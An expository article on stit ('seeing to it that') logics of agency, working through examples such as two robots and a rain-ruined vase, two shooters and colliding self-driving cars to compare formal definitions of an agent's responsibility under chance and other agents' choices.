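# Logics of agency and the responsibility of AI agents for events they do not fully control

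## What does a logic of agency say that an agent does?

Logics of agency are formal systems for reasoning about what agents do and what they could have done instead. The best-known family is called *stit*, short for "seeing to it that". Its basic sentence has the form "agent x sees to it that φ", where φ stands for any statement about how things turn out, such as "the door is open" or "the payment has gone through". The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed the original stit operator in the 1980s, and philosophers and computer scientists have since used stit logics to define responsibility. They want a precise way to determine who brought about an outcome. This is hardest when an agent controls only part of what happens, because other agents act at the same time and some events are a matter of chance. Robots and software agents usually act under these conditions.

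*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces the idea of describing action with a whole sentence to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed "doing" as making something be so or not be so. Modern logicians returned to the idea mainly from law and ethics, where they needed to write down duties of the form "Y ought to see to it that ...". On Belnap's account, Brian Chellas gave the first such logic with an explicit semantics in 1969, and in the 1970s Lennart Åqvist suggested picturing agency on a tree of the kind game theorists draw. Belnap preferred sentences to a theory of actions as events partly because sentences, unlike events, can be negated. One can write "x did not see to it that φ" and put that sentence inside a longer one, which is useful when omissions matter.

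### Two robots and a vase

*Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) describes two agents who can move a precious vase indoors or outdoors. If the vase is outside when it rains, it gets wet and is ruined. Suppose the agents are household robots, A and B. Each either carries the vase outside or leaves it alone, and if both choose to carry it, they carry it together. Today A carries it out, B leaves it alone, and it rains.

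Three things are open before the robots act: what A does, what B does, and the weather. Each can go two ways, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete ways for things to go, which logicians call possible worlds. Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* models the story with the same eight worlds, numbered as they are below, but with Alice and Bob in place of the robots. World w3 is what actually happens.

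| World | Robot A | Robot B | Weather | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | carries | carries | rain | outside, ruined |
| w2 | carries | carries | dry | outside, intact |
| **w3** | **carries** | **leaves it** | **rain** | **outside, ruined** |
| w4 | carries | leaves it | dry | outside, intact |
| w5 | leaves it | carries | rain | outside, ruined |
| w6 | leaves it | carries | dry | outside, intact |
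| w7 | leaves it | leaves it | rain | inside, intact |
| w8 | leaves it | leaves it | dry | inside, intact |

In stit, a *choice* is the set of worlds that an agent's action leaves open. A has two choices. Carrying the vase leaves open w1 to w4, and leaving it alone leaves open w5 to w8. B's two choices divide the same eight worlds differently. Carrying the vase leaves open {w1, w2, w5, w6}, and leaving it alone leaves open {w3, w4, w7, w8}. The model includes nothing else about the action, such as how A grips the vase or which door it uses. For this reason, *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) groups stit with the theories that identify an action with its result, and contrasts it with theories that also describe the means, as in "I bring it about that the computer is on by pushing the power button".

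A statement is *settled*, written □, when it is true in every world still possible, so no choice affects whether it is true. "If the vase is ruined, it is raining" is settled here, but "it is raining" is not. The symbol ◇ marks a statement that is true in at least one possible world.

The formula [A]φ means "A, by its present choice, guarantees φ", and it is true when φ holds in every world of the choice that A makes. At w3 that choice is {w1, w2, w3, w4}. The vase is outside in all four worlds, so [A]*outside* is true. It is ruined in w1 and w3 but intact in w2 and w4, so [A]*ruined* is false. Robot A therefore saw to it that the vase was outside, but not that it was ruined. B guaranteed neither, since B's choice leaves open two worlds with the vase outside and two with it inside.

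Many people will object to this, since A took the vase out and the vase is ruined because it was out. Requiring a guarantee is demanding, and most of the definitions of responsibility that logicians have built on stit try to relax this requirement in some way.

Whether A guarantees the ruin also depends on what was still open when A moved. Suppose the rain had been certain all along. Then the even-numbered worlds are no longer possible, and A's carrying leaves only w1 and w3 open. The vase is ruined in both of these but survives in w7, so A now guarantees the ruin, even though the robot moves exactly as it did when the rain was uncertain.

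### Guaranteeing what would have happened anyway

The operator [A]φ defined above is the *Chellas operator*. It implies that every agent guarantees whatever is settled (□φ → [A]φ), including the truths of arithmetic, which looks wrong at first sight. In the version with certain rain, "it is raining" is true in every remaining world, and therefore in every world of A's choice, so A "sees to it" that it rains, and so does B. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes on stit, uses settled rain to make the same point.

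John Horty and Nuel Belnap took up a stricter operator in *The deliberative stit* (1995). An agent sees to it that φ in the *deliberative* sense when two conditions hold:

- φ is true in every world of the agent's present choice;
- φ is false in at least one world that was possible at that moment.

In symbols this is [A]φ ∧ ¬□φ, which says that the agent's choice guarantees φ and that φ was not already settled. The second clause rules out the rain and the arithmetic, because they would have been true whatever the agent chose. Horty and Belnap's deliberative operator also simplified Belnap and Perloff's original one, the *achievement stit*, under which φ is true now because of an earlier choice by the agent and could have been false at this instant had the agent chosen otherwise. As Herzig and colleagues explain, the deliberative version moves the decisive choice to the present moment, so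 there is no need to compare instants on different courses of events. Despite its name, it does not require the agent to deliberate or to act deliberately.

The stricter operator is harder to calculate with because an agent can see to a conjunction without seeing to each half of it, which cannot happen with the Chellas operator. If rain is certain, for example, A deliberatively sees to it that *the vase is outside and it is raining*, since that combination was avoidable, but does not see to it that *it is raining*. There is no need to choose between the two operators, because each can be defined from the other using □, as Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) note in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*. One can calculate with [A]φ and add ¬□φ whenever avoidability matters. Streit calls the combined formula "active responsibility".

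The deliberative operator also gives a usable account of refraining. B refrained from seeing to it that the vase was outside, because B had a choice that would have guaranteed this and did not take it. It would be odd to say that B refrained from seeing to it that it rained, because B never could have done so. The Ruhr University Bochum notes show that refraining from seeing to something is equivalent to seeing to it that one does not see to it. So an omission can count as something an agent does, which Belnap meant to allow by preferring sentences to events.

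### Choices made together

For a group G, [G]φ means that the group guarantees φ by what its members now choose, whatever else happens. The group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices. At w3, A carries the vase and B leaves it alone, and these choices overlap in {w3, w4}. One of those worlds is dry, so even together the two robots did not guarantee that the vase would be ruined. They could have guaranteed that it stayed intact by both leaving it alone, because it is intact in both of the worlds that this choice allows, w7 and w8.

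Stit logics normally also assume *independence of agents*, which means that every combination of the agents' available choices is possible. The eight worlds satisfy this assumption because each of A's choices overlaps with each of B's. The four overlaps are {w1, w2}, {w3, w4}, {w5, w6} and {w7, w8}.

Sergot reports two reasons that stit theorists have given for assuming that agents' simultaneous choices are independent. Ming Xu argues that a choice should be a real alternative, one that is up to that agent alone to realise. Belnap and Perloff argue that what is open to one agent can depend on another agent's choice only if that choice lies in the causal past, and simultaneous choices do not lie in each other's past.

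Sergot is not persuaded that independence should always be assumed. In his version of the vase story, the two agents cannot both move the vase, which deletes w1 and w2 and leaves six possibilities. A and B do not both carry the vase in any remaining world, so independence fails. Herzig and colleagues give a similar case, in which two people stand before a door too narrow for them to go through together, though each can go through if the other stays put. They suggest that independence is acceptable for choosing or trying, since both people can try the door, but much less so for succeeding. On that reading, "carries" in the table has to mean something like "takes hold of the vase and heads out", which two robots can do at once.

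The independence assumption implies that no agent can make another agent do anything. In symbols, [A][B]φ → □φ for distinct A and B. Suppose A's choice guarantees that B guarantees φ, and let w be any possible world. By independence, the choice B makes at w overlaps with A's actual choice, so some world v is in both. Because v is in A's choice, B guarantees φ at v, and so φ holds throughout B's choice, including at w. Since w was arbitrary, φ holds at every possible world.

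The six-world version shows what happens otherwise. If A carries the vase, only w3 and w4 remain, and B leaves the vase alone in both. So A sees to it that B sees to it that B leaves the vase alone, although it was possible for B to carry it. Whether this sensibly describes two robots depends on why they cannot both carry the vase, which the model does not specify.

This consequence is a less serious problem than it seems for systems in which one program gives orders to another, provided the order comes before the response, because independence constrains only choices made at the same moment. Sergot splits some of his examples into successive steps for this reason. He also warns that splitting won't solve every case, since modellers often have good reason to represent a sequence of actions as a single step.

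### The tree behind the table

The table leaves out time, which standard stit models include. These models consist of *moments* arranged in a tree that branches only towards the future. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, representing a full course of events. Many histories run through the moment at which the robots act, and each row of the table stands for one way those histories can continue. The choices available to an agent at a moment divide the histories running through it into groups. Each agent's choice narrows the possible histories to one group without selecting a single history, and the histories that remain are those compatible with every agent's choice.

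This is why stit theorists evaluate statements at a moment *on a history*. At the moment of choice, "the vase will be ruined" is true on some histories running through that moment and false on others. As time passes, fewer histories remain possible and more becomes settled. In the version of the story where rain is certain, the robot chooses later, at a moment through which only rainy histories run.

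Balbiani and colleagues showed that plain possible worlds, with a relation for each agent, can replace the tree when formulas are about individual agents and contain no temporal vocabulary. Streit's timeless logic does the same for groups, and it is enough to handle the vase example.

### What counts as responsible, and what counts as an agent

People use "responsible" for several different things, and stit authors have not always kept them apart. Streit remarks that what one writer in this literature calls responsibility another calls actual causation, or even blameworthiness. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) distinguishes them more carefully. It calls an agent *causally* responsible for a state of affairs when the agent is its material author. Blame and praise also require a system of norms, and usually some view of what the agent knew and intended. The responsibility is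 *moral* if the norms are moral and *legal* if they come from the law, and the two can differ for the same event. Stit formulas such as [A]φ ∧ ¬□φ cover only the causal part. They contain no norms, so these must be added before anyone can judge moral or legal responsibility.

Responsibility also differs in timing. *Forward-looking* responsibility is a duty that someone has before the event, as when a household puts robot A in charge of keeping the vase dry. *Backward-looking* responsibility is a judgement passed after the event, as in Ramírez Abarca's example of a judge trying a murder case. Most definitions built on stit are of backward-looking responsibility.

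Ramírez Abarca counts persons, computer programs and robots as possible agents, but also gives them mental states. In basic stit, as Streit defines its models, each agent has only a division of the possible worlds into choices, and needs no beliefs, goals or body. To treat a piece of software as an agent, one lists the commands it could issue at a given point and works out which outcomes each command leaves open.

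A deterministic program with a fixed input issues only one command. If the model contains only what the program will in fact do, the program has a single choice containing every possible world, so it guarantees only what is already settled. It then never sees to anything in the deliberative sense, whatever damage follows. To get a different answer, the modeller has to count as possible some commands that the program was never going to issue, for instance because its designers could have written it otherwise or its input might have been different.

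## How can a logic represent events that no agent controls?

Neither robot controls the rain in the vase story. One simple way to express this is to consider the group of all agents, Ag. If φ is true but the agents' combined choices did not guarantee it, then φ *merely happens*, written φ ∧ ¬[Ag]φ.

At w3, the robots' joint choice leaves both w3 and w4 possible. It rains in w3 but not in w4, so the rain merely happens. The vase is outside in both worlds, so the robots brought that about. The test gives the right result in both cases, but it also implies that the vase's ruin merely happens, because the robots did not jointly guarantee it, even though A carried the vase out.

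This happens with any outcome that depends partly on chance. The vase is ruined when it is outside *and* it rains. Agents who guarantee a conjunction guarantee both parts, so robots that do not guarantee the rain cannot guarantee the ruin, however much they contribute to it. The test also gives the same result at w1, where both robots carry the vase, and at w5, where only B does.

A second question separates the rain from the ruin. Could the robots together have guaranteed the opposite?

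| True at w3 | Did the robots' joint choice guarantee it? | Could another joint choice have guaranteed the opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| The vase is outside | yes | yes |
| It is raining | no | no |
| The vase is ruined | no | yes, if both leave the vase alone |

None of the four joint choices guarantees rain or dry weather, so the rain is uncontrolled in this stronger sense, but the ruin is not. Rain that had been certain all along would also be uncontrolled, but it would not "merely happen", because every group trivially guarantees what is settled. Even the stronger test does not single out A, since it refers only to what all the agents do together. The distinction between doing and happening is therefore not enough to assign responsibility. One also has to look at what each agent could have done, and the answer depends partly on how the model represents the rain.

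### Leaving several outcomes open

The eight-world table uses the simplest method, in which the agents' joint choice leaves more than one outcome possible. In *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013) attribute this method to John Horty's logic of group agency. They contrast it with models that Lorini and Schwarzentruber used in 2011, in which a joint choice by all the agents fixes exactly one outcome.

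The paper's example has seven worlds. One agent has three choices and the other has two, which makes six joint choices. Five of these leave a single world open, and the sixth leaves two, so chance affects the outcome only if the agents choose that pair of actions. Horty's arrangement lets a modeller specify which joint choices leave the outcome to chance without describing where the chance comes from.

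If each joint choice fixes one outcome, all the agents together guarantee everything that is true, so nothing merely happens. A modeller with only two robots then has to pick one kind of weather for each of their four joint choices. The weather is settled if it is the same for all four, and otherwise the robots control it. Suppose that only w1, w3, w6 and w8 are possible, so that it rains exactly when A carries the vase. Independence still holds, and A now sees to it that it rains, even in the stricter deliberative sense.

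*Doing without nature* (Van De Putte, Tamminga and Duijf, 2017) gives a less crude way to remove chance. It proves that every model with chance can be turned into a one-outcome model with the same number of agents. The original is a "bounded morphic image" of the new model, which means a map from the new worlds to the old ones preserves the truth of formulas about the agents' individual choices.

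For example, in a version of the vase story, each robot has a hidden switch, which it sets to 0 or 1 as it acts, and it rains exactly when the two settings differ. Each robot now has four choices, and each of the sixteen joint choices fixes one outcome. Neither robot controls the rain, because the other's setting may match its own or differ. Erasing the switches while keeping the weather gives back the original eight worlds, and every formula built from □, [A] and [B] keeps its truth value.

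Unlike formulas about individual robots, formulas about the pair can distinguish the two models, because the robots jointly guarantee the rain in the sixteen-world model but not in the eight-world model. A logic that describes only individual choices therefore cannot express whether the world contains any chance. This difference matters a good deal once groups can be responsible for things, because the sixteen-world model, which has the switches, makes the pair responsible for the rain.

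### Nature as an extra agent

Another option is to treat the weather as an agent. *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) considers agents who can be mistaken about others' choices, and lets these others include a special agent called "nature". In the vase story, nature (N) has two choices. Rain leaves open w1, w3, w5 and w7, and dry weather leaves open the rest. The choices of A, B and N together always fix a single world.

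This lets us combine a robot's choice with the weather. At w3, the choices of A and N leave open w1 and w3, and the vase is ruined in both. The choices of B and N leave open w3 and w7, and in w7 the vase is safe indoors. So A's carrying and the rain were together enough to ruin the vase, whatever B did, but B's choice and the rain were not. This comparison distinguishes A from B, which the test for what merely happens does not.

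If nature is treated as an agent, it satisfies the same formulas as any other agent. It guarantees the rain, and the rain was not already settled, so nature meets the definition of active responsibility for it. A modeller who does not want to blame nature has to add a rule exempting it, which nothing in the logic itself justifies, and must also decide how to treat mixed groups such as A and N. The modeller also has to decide whether to hold nature's choice fixed when asking what A could have avoided, and this can change the verdict on A. Treating nature as an agent suits planning better than blame, because a planner may want to prepare for bad weather as if for an opponent's move.

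Independence causes a different problem, because it requires each of nature's choices to be compatible with everything the robots could be doing at the same moment. This is reasonable for rain, but not for an event that depends on what a robot does. For example, the vase can slip from A's grip only if A picks it up. If "the vase slips" is one of nature's choices, independence requires a possible world in which A leaves the vase alone and it still slips from A's grip.

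One can avoid this by making nature's choice conditional, as in "the vase slips if A picks it up". But every world where A leaves the vase alone then contains a fact about whether it would have slipped, and people who think that chance is real may deny this. Horty's arrangement does not need such a fact. It can leave two outcomes open when A picks up the vase and only one when A does not, like the uneven seven-world example. Alternatively, nature can choose after the robots have acted, when independence no longer applies.

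### Labelling each agent's contribution

*The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot, 2008) includes the environment without making it an agent. The basic unit is a *transition*, a single step of a system from one state to the next. Each transition has a label that describes what happens during the step, and a function picks out each agent's contribution, which Sergot calls its "strand". The label can be a list with one entry for each agent and one for the environment. For w3, the list would be "A carries, B leaves it, rain".

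[G]φ is true of a transition when φ is true of every transition from the same starting state in which the members of G make the same contributions as in that transition. The environment is not in the set of agents, so it cannot belong to G and needs no exemption from blame. Without the independence assumption, the modeller lists the transitions that can occur, and is free to list only ones in which the vase slips when A picks it up and not otherwise.

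Labels can also describe events that nobody performs. In one of Sergot's examples, two agents stand at either end of a table with a vase on it. When only one of them lifts, the table tilts and the vase slides off and smashes on the floor. Sergot writes "the vase falls" without naming an agent, because falling is not an action that the vase or anyone else performs. But the two agents' contributions together guarantee the fall, so it is fully under their joint control, unlike rain, which also has no performer.

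The environment's entry does not affect what a group guarantees, however. A still does not guarantee the ruin at w3, because another transition has the same contribution from A and dry weather. To express that A's carrying and the rain were together enough, one would have to compare transitions that share an environment entry. This in effect lets nature back into groups, though without independence. The modeller also has to decide where to put chance, because Sergot allows transitions with the same label to end in different states. For example, the modeller might put rain in the label but let the resulting states differ in whether a fallen vase breaks.

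### Naming events separately from actions

Some logics have names for events. Xu's *Combinations of Stit and Actions* defines events on the branching tree of histories. A transition pairs a stretch of the past with an outcome that comes after it, and an event is a non-empty set of transitions that occurs at most once in any history. Some events are actions, and each action is associated with an agent. The language can express "by doing e, α sees to it that φ", for example "by carrying the vase, A sees to it that the vase is outside".

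Xu's postulates help distinguish events from actions. Two different actions by the same agent cannot share a transition. Rain and A's carrying share the transition that leads to w3, so a modeller who lists carrying among A's actions cannot also list rain there. Xu assumes that different agents' actions are independent, but does not extend this assumption to events in general, so no postulate is violated if the vase can slip only in histories where A carries it. Xu's later paper *Actions as Events* (2012) adds ways of composing events into larger ones, including group actions that take place simultaneously or in sequence.

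Naming the action does not make its effects more certain. A dry history is still possible when A carries the vase, so A still does not see to the ruin *by carrying the vase*. Connecting the carrying to the ruin requires a relation between events that is weaker than a guarantee. *Causation in branching time (i)* (Xu, 1997) defines causal relations by introducing a background circumstance under which one event follows another.

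*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) gives a relation that a computer can calculate. For each event, it lists the facts that must hold before the event can occur (its preconditions) and the facts the event makes true or false. An *automatic event* occurs whenever all its preconditions hold, unless another event takes priority. An action also needs an agent to perform it. If the agent could perform it and does not, an omission occurs instead.

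Under Berreby and colleagues' definition, one event causes an automatic event if both occur and the first makes one of the second's preconditions true. Being outside is a precondition of the vase's ruin, and A made it true by carrying the vase out. A's action therefore caused the ruin, as most people would expect. The start of the rain also caused it. If B could have brought the vase back in before the rain but didn't, B's omission was a cause too, because they give an omission the opposite effects to the omitted action.

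They use a weaker relation, *enabling*, when the later event is somebody's decision. In their example, John tells Pat where Sam is, and Pat harms Sam. John enables Pat's action, and Pat causes the harm. The distinction between automatic events and decisions matters for responsibility because a chain of causes can run through any number of automatic events but stops at the next agent's choice.

The drawback is that the model leaves out chance. An automatic event must occur once its preconditions hold, and the alternative scenarios differ only in what agents do. It rains only if the modeller wrote rain into the starting facts or the rules. One can ask whether B could still have saved the vase after A carried it outside, but not whether it might not have rained.

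### Events that an earlier action made more likely

An agent often makes a later event more likely without guaranteeing it or supplying a necessary condition for it. Suppose the vase stands in the middle of a shelf, and A can push it to the edge or leave it where it is. Later a passing lorry shakes the shelf with a strength from 1 to 10 that nobody controls. The vase falls and breaks at a strength of 6 or more if it is at the edge, but only at 10 if it is in the middle. A pushes it to the edge, the strength is 7, and the vase breaks.

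A model that merely allows both results after each of A's choices cannot represent the added risk of the edge. The vase may break or survive in either position, so swapping "edge" and "middle" would not change which results are possible.

Treating nature as an agent works better if its ten choices are the ten tremor strengths. Any tremor that would break the vase in the middle would also break it at the edge, but some tremors would break it only at the edge. The edge is therefore riskier, which we can establish without probabilities. How *much* riskier depends on how likely the stronger tremors are, so working that out requires numbers such as Broersen's probabilities, which represent what the acting agent believes about the others' choices.

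This comparison is easiest if A's push and the tremor happen in the same step. If nature chooses after A acts, its choices following each of A's actions are separate sets of histories, and the modeller has to identify which ones represent the same tremor. Sergot's labels make this straightforward, because the entry "strength 7" can appear on transitions from both positions, but they don't give that entry a probability.

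Under the rules of Berreby and colleagues, A's push caused the breakage because it made true a precondition of the fall from the edge. The push would also have counted as a cause if the tremor's strength had been 10, even though the vase would then have broken anyway. Berreby and colleagues detect such cases with a separate counterfactual test, which reruns the scenario with A's decision reversed. Neither the rules nor the test accounts for how likely a strong tremor was when A pushed the vase.

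## When is one agent responsible if chance and other agents also played a part?

Robot A took a vase outside, robot B left it alone, and rain ruined it. Most people would say that A is responsible for the damage and B is not. But this judgment is hard to express in a formula, because A did not control the rain and could not have stopped B from carrying the vase out.

Streit compares three definitions from the stit literature. They apply to a single agent or to a group, G, and Ag∖G stands for all the agents outside G. The formula ⟨H⟩φ means that φ is possible given what the group H does, which is true when φ holds in at least one world of H's present choice.

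| Responsibility | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Active | [G]φ ∧ ¬□φ | G's choice guaranteed φ, and φ was not settled anyway |
| Passive, others free | φ ∧ ◇[G]¬φ | φ happened, and G had a choice that would have excluded it whatever the others did |
| Passive, others fixed | φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]¬φ | φ happened, and G had a choice that would have excluded it given what the others did |

Active responsibility is again the deliberative stit operator. Streit credits the others-free definition to Bentzen's *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2010). *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao 2018) uses the same idea and illustrates it with a California case in which a four-year-old accidentally shot and killed a two-year-old cousin with a gun that the victim's grandfather had not locked away. The paper treats the grandfather as the only agent. Leaving the gun out did not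 guarantee a death, so he was not actively responsible for it. But hiding the gun would have prevented the death, so he was responsible in the others-free sense, which Naumov and Tao connect with legal liability for negligence. Their later *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* (2021) shows that one can define being blamable in terms of seeing to it, but not the other way round.

The others-fixed definition comes from Sergot, who designed it for cases like the vase.

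### The vase under each definition

In world w3, A carries the vase, B leaves it and it rains. Nobody is actively responsible in this world, because neither robot guaranteed the ruin.

If the others' choices are not held fixed, A is responsible only if A had a choice that would have kept the vase intact whatever B did. A's only alternative was to leave the vase alone, but then w5 would still have been possible, where B carries it out into the rain. A is therefore not responsible. B is not responsible either, because if B had carried the vase, w1 and w5 would still have been possible, and the vase is ruined in both.

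To test A, we hold B's actual choice fixed, which leaves w3, w4, w7 and w8. Had A left the vase alone, only w7 and w8 would have remained, and the vase is intact in both. So ⟨B⟩[Ag]¬*ruined* is true and A is responsible. To test B, we hold A's carrying fixed, which leaves w1 to w4. B can narrow these to {w1, w2} or to {w3, w4}, and each pair includes a world where the vase is ruined. So B is not responsible, and this definition agrees with what most people would say.

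Sergot rejects some simpler formulas. One makes A responsible if the vase *would* have been intact had A acted differently, but w5 rules that out. Weakening "would" to "might", a proposal Sergot finds in Ingmar Pörn's 1977 work, makes too many agents responsible. Had B carried the vase outside, it might not have rained, so the vase might have been intact. Under this formula, B would be responsible for the vase's ruin because it did *not* take the vase outside.

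If agents' choices are independent, any agent who is passively responsible with the others free is also passively responsible with the others fixed. This is because an agent who could have excluded the harm whatever the others did could also have excluded it alongside what they actually did. The converse does not always hold, since in the vase example an agent is responsible only with the others fixed. Streit gives a three-world model in which an agent is responsible with the others free but not with the others fixed, but that model violates independence because one of A's choices does not overlap with one of B's.

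The difference also depends on who moves first. Suppose B decides first and leaves the vase alone, and then A chooses. Only w3, w4, w7 and w8 are still possible when A chooses, so A has a choice that excludes the ruin and is now responsible with the others free as well. Shi (2023) makes the same point in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* about executive clemency in Montana, where a board must recommend clemency before the governor can grant it. If the board recommends it and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the prisoner staying in prison, because the governor could have prevented it at that stage. If the governor had to decide first, the board could still block the release afterwards, so the governor could not prevent the prisoner from staying in prison and would not be responsible for it.

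### Two shooters

Streit then gives a case in which all three definitions fail. Someone makes Alice and Bob shoot at an innocent person, and each can secretly load a blank or a bullet. Blanks are harmless, one bullet may kill, and two bullets certainly kill. Both know this, both load bullets, and the victim dies. Streit thinks each is at least partly responsible, which is hard to dispute.

Alice is not actively responsible, because her bullet would have left the victim a chance of survival if Bob had loaded a blank. Loading a blank herself would not have ruled out the death, whether Bob's choice is left free or his bullet is held fixed, since his bullet might have killed the victim. The same reasoning applies to Bob. As a pair they are responsible under all three definitions, because together they guaranteed a death that they could together have ruled out, but neither is individually responsible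 under any of them.

Sergot discusses a firing squad with the same feature. Eight people fire, no individual shot is bound to kill, and on this occasion all the shots happen to be fatal. With the others fixed, only the eight together are responsible. Sergot therefore offers a second formula:

φ ∧ [G]⟨Ag⟩φ ∧ ¬□⟨Ag⟩φ

Under this formula, G is responsible if the harm happened, G's choice kept it possible whatever the others did, and the agents had a joint choice that would have excluded it. Each member of the firing squad is therefore responsible, and so is Alice, since her bullet might kill even if Bob's gun holds a blank. The formula also works for the vase. A is responsible because carrying it keeps the ruin possible whatever B does. B is not responsible for leaving the vase alone, because the ruin would have been impossible if A had left it alone too.

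This formula avoids probabilities, but it goes wrong on a simpler case of Streit's, in which Alice and Bob push a parked car down a hill and neither is strong enough to do it alone. If Bob does not push, the crash is impossible even if Alice does, so the formula does not make Alice individually responsible. The same is true of Bob. Streit leaves open whether they should be responsible. Under both passive definitions they are, because either could have prevented the crash by not pushing, and it would be odd to hold neither of them responsible.

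### Options that make the harm less likely

Streit's own fix is to hold an agent responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had an option that would have made it less likely. To express this, Streit gives every possible world a positive weight for its relative likelihood. [G]ᵏφ then means that φ has chance k given G's choice. The chance k is the total weight of the worlds in that choice where φ is true, divided by the total weight of all the worlds in the choice.

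There are again two versions:

- **Others free:** φ ∧ [G]ᵏφ ∧ ◇[G]ᶜφ, where k > c. Given only G's own choice, the chance of φ was k, and another choice by G would have made it c.
- **Others fixed:** φ ∧ [Ag]ᵏφ ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩[Ag]ᶜφ, where k > c. Given what everyone did, the chance of φ was k, and with the others' actions unchanged G could have made it c.

Suppose that the chance of rain is 30% whatever the robots do, and that each robot is as likely to carry the vase as to leave it. We can represent this by giving each rainy world weight 3 and each dry world weight 7. The worlds where A carries the vase then have a total weight of 20. The vase is ruined in two of them, w1 and w3, which have a combined weight of 6, so the chance of ruin is 30%. If A leaves the vase, it is ruined only in w5, so the chance is 3/20, or 15%.

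For the shooters, suppose that a single bullet kills half the time, and that each shooter is as likely to load a bullet as a blank. If Alice loads a bullet, the chance of death is 100% when Bob also loads one and 50% when he does not, which averages 75%. If she loads a blank, the chances are 50% and 0%, which average 25%.

| Agent | Others free: chance of harm, actual choice and alternative | Others fixed: chance of harm, actual choice and alternative | Responsible? |
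|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 30% and 15% | 30% and 0% | yes, in both versions |
| Robot B | 15% and 30% | 30% and 30% | no, in both versions |
| Alice (or Bob) | 75% and 25% | 100% and 50% | yes, in both versions |

Both versions give the expected answer every time. For the vase, this depends on the weights, although Streit remarks that any positive weights would do. If we raise the weight of w5 from 3 to 30, so that rain becomes very likely when B alone carries the vase, the chance of ruin if A leaves the vase alone rises to 30/47, or about 64%. A is then no longer responsible in the others-free version. The results in the table hold as long as the rain does not depend on what the robots do.

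The older definitions are special cases of these two, with one of the chances set to 0 or 1. In the others-free version, k = 1 means that G guaranteed the outcome and had a choice that did not guarantee it, which is active responsibility. In the same version, c = 0 means that G had a choice that excluded the outcome, which is passive responsibility with the others free. In the others-fixed version, c = 0 gives Sergot's passive definition.

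Setting k = 1 in the others-fixed version gives a formula that is not among the original three:

[Ag]φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖G⟩¬[Ag]φ

Under this definition, a group G is responsible for an outcome if everyone's actions together guaranteed it and, given what the others did, G had a choice that would have left it unguaranteed. Alice meets this definition because she could have reduced a certain death to a possible one, but A does not meet it for the vase because the robots' actions never guaranteed the ruin. Streit did not know of anyone who had suggested this definition, but Sergot had given an equivalent one, [Ag]φ ∧ ¬[Ag∖G]φ, in a 2021 talk. The formula means that all the agents together guaranteed the outcome and those outside G did not guarantee it by themselves.

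The table shows why the non-probabilistic definitions pass one test and fail another. With the other agents' actions fixed, A could have reduced the chance of harm to 0%, and Alice could have lowered it from 100%. Suppose instead that two bullets kill only 90% of the time. Alice could then have reduced the chance from 90% to 50%. Neither figure is 0% or 100%, so none of the special cases applies to her, although she is surely still responsible.

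Sergot's second formula still works after this change, because it depends only on whether Alice kept the death possible. It fails when every option leaves the harm possible. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health-care program that chooses between three treatments, with a 55%, 30% or 10% chance that the patient dies. If the program picks the first and the patient dies, it can count as responsible only under a definition that uses probabilities, since no treatment rules out death.

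### Should the others' actions be held fixed?

Streit concludes that neither probabilistic version is right in general. They rest on different assumptions, and the modeller should choose between them according to the situation. Streit's clearest guidance is that it makes sense to hold the other agents' actions fixed if the agent knows what they will do, and more sense to leave them free if it does not.

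Some cases support this advice. Suppose robots A and B approach each other in a corridor, and each picks the north or the south side at the same moment. B picks north nine times out of ten, so A sensibly picks south. This time B also picks south, and they collide. If we treat B's choice as open, A's choice carried a 10% risk of collision and the alternative a 90% risk, so A is not responsible. If we hold B's choice fixed, going north would have reduced the chance of a collision from 100% to 0%, so A is responsible. It seems right that the answer should depend on whether A could see which way B was going.

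Knowledge is a worse guide when both robots carry the vase and it rains. If each knows that the other will carry it, we should hold the other's action fixed. The chance of ruin is then 30% whether or not A carries the vase, and the same is true for B, so neither is responsible. If neither knows what the other will do, the chance is 30% if a robot carries the vase and 15% if it leaves it alone, so both are responsible. It would be strange if the robots could escape responsibility by being better informed. Streit says that knowledge is only one consideration that can separate the two versions, but this case suggests that it sometimes favours the wrong one.

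Leaving the others free creates a different problem, because the formula averages over their possible choices and so needs a probability for each. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, reject the use of such probabilities in judging responsibility. In their example, a squad of soldiers is ordered to shoot an innocent prisoner. Even if at least one of the others is very likely to shoot, no soldier should be able to use that as an excuse. If any one bullet is certain to kill, and there is a 99% chance that another soldier fires, then a soldier who fires raises the chance of death by only one percentage point. That soldier is still responsible under Streit's yes-or-no definition, but a *degree* of responsibility based on the size of the increase would be very small.

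Hiller and Heitzig assign probabilities to chance events with known odds, but not to other agents' choices or events with unknown odds, which they treat only as possibilities. This removes the soldier's excuse, but it also ignores what an agent may reasonably expect from others, such as B's habit of going north, which was A's best defence in the corridor.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives an example in which two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop. The second car would have had a 60% chance. Neither car is individually responsible under any of the three stit definitions, because braking might not have worked.

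Mu and Najib measure how much each car added to the chance of a crash, first with the other car's behaviour fixed and then with the other car doing its best to avoid a crash. They average the two using the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a total among contributors:

- With the second car not braking, the first car could have cut the chance of a crash from 100% to 20%. With the second car braking, it could have cut it from 60% to 12%. The reductions are 80 and 48 points, and the average is 64.
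- The second car could have cut the chance from 100% to 60%, or from 20% to 12% if the first car braked. The reductions are 40 and 8 points, and the average is 24.

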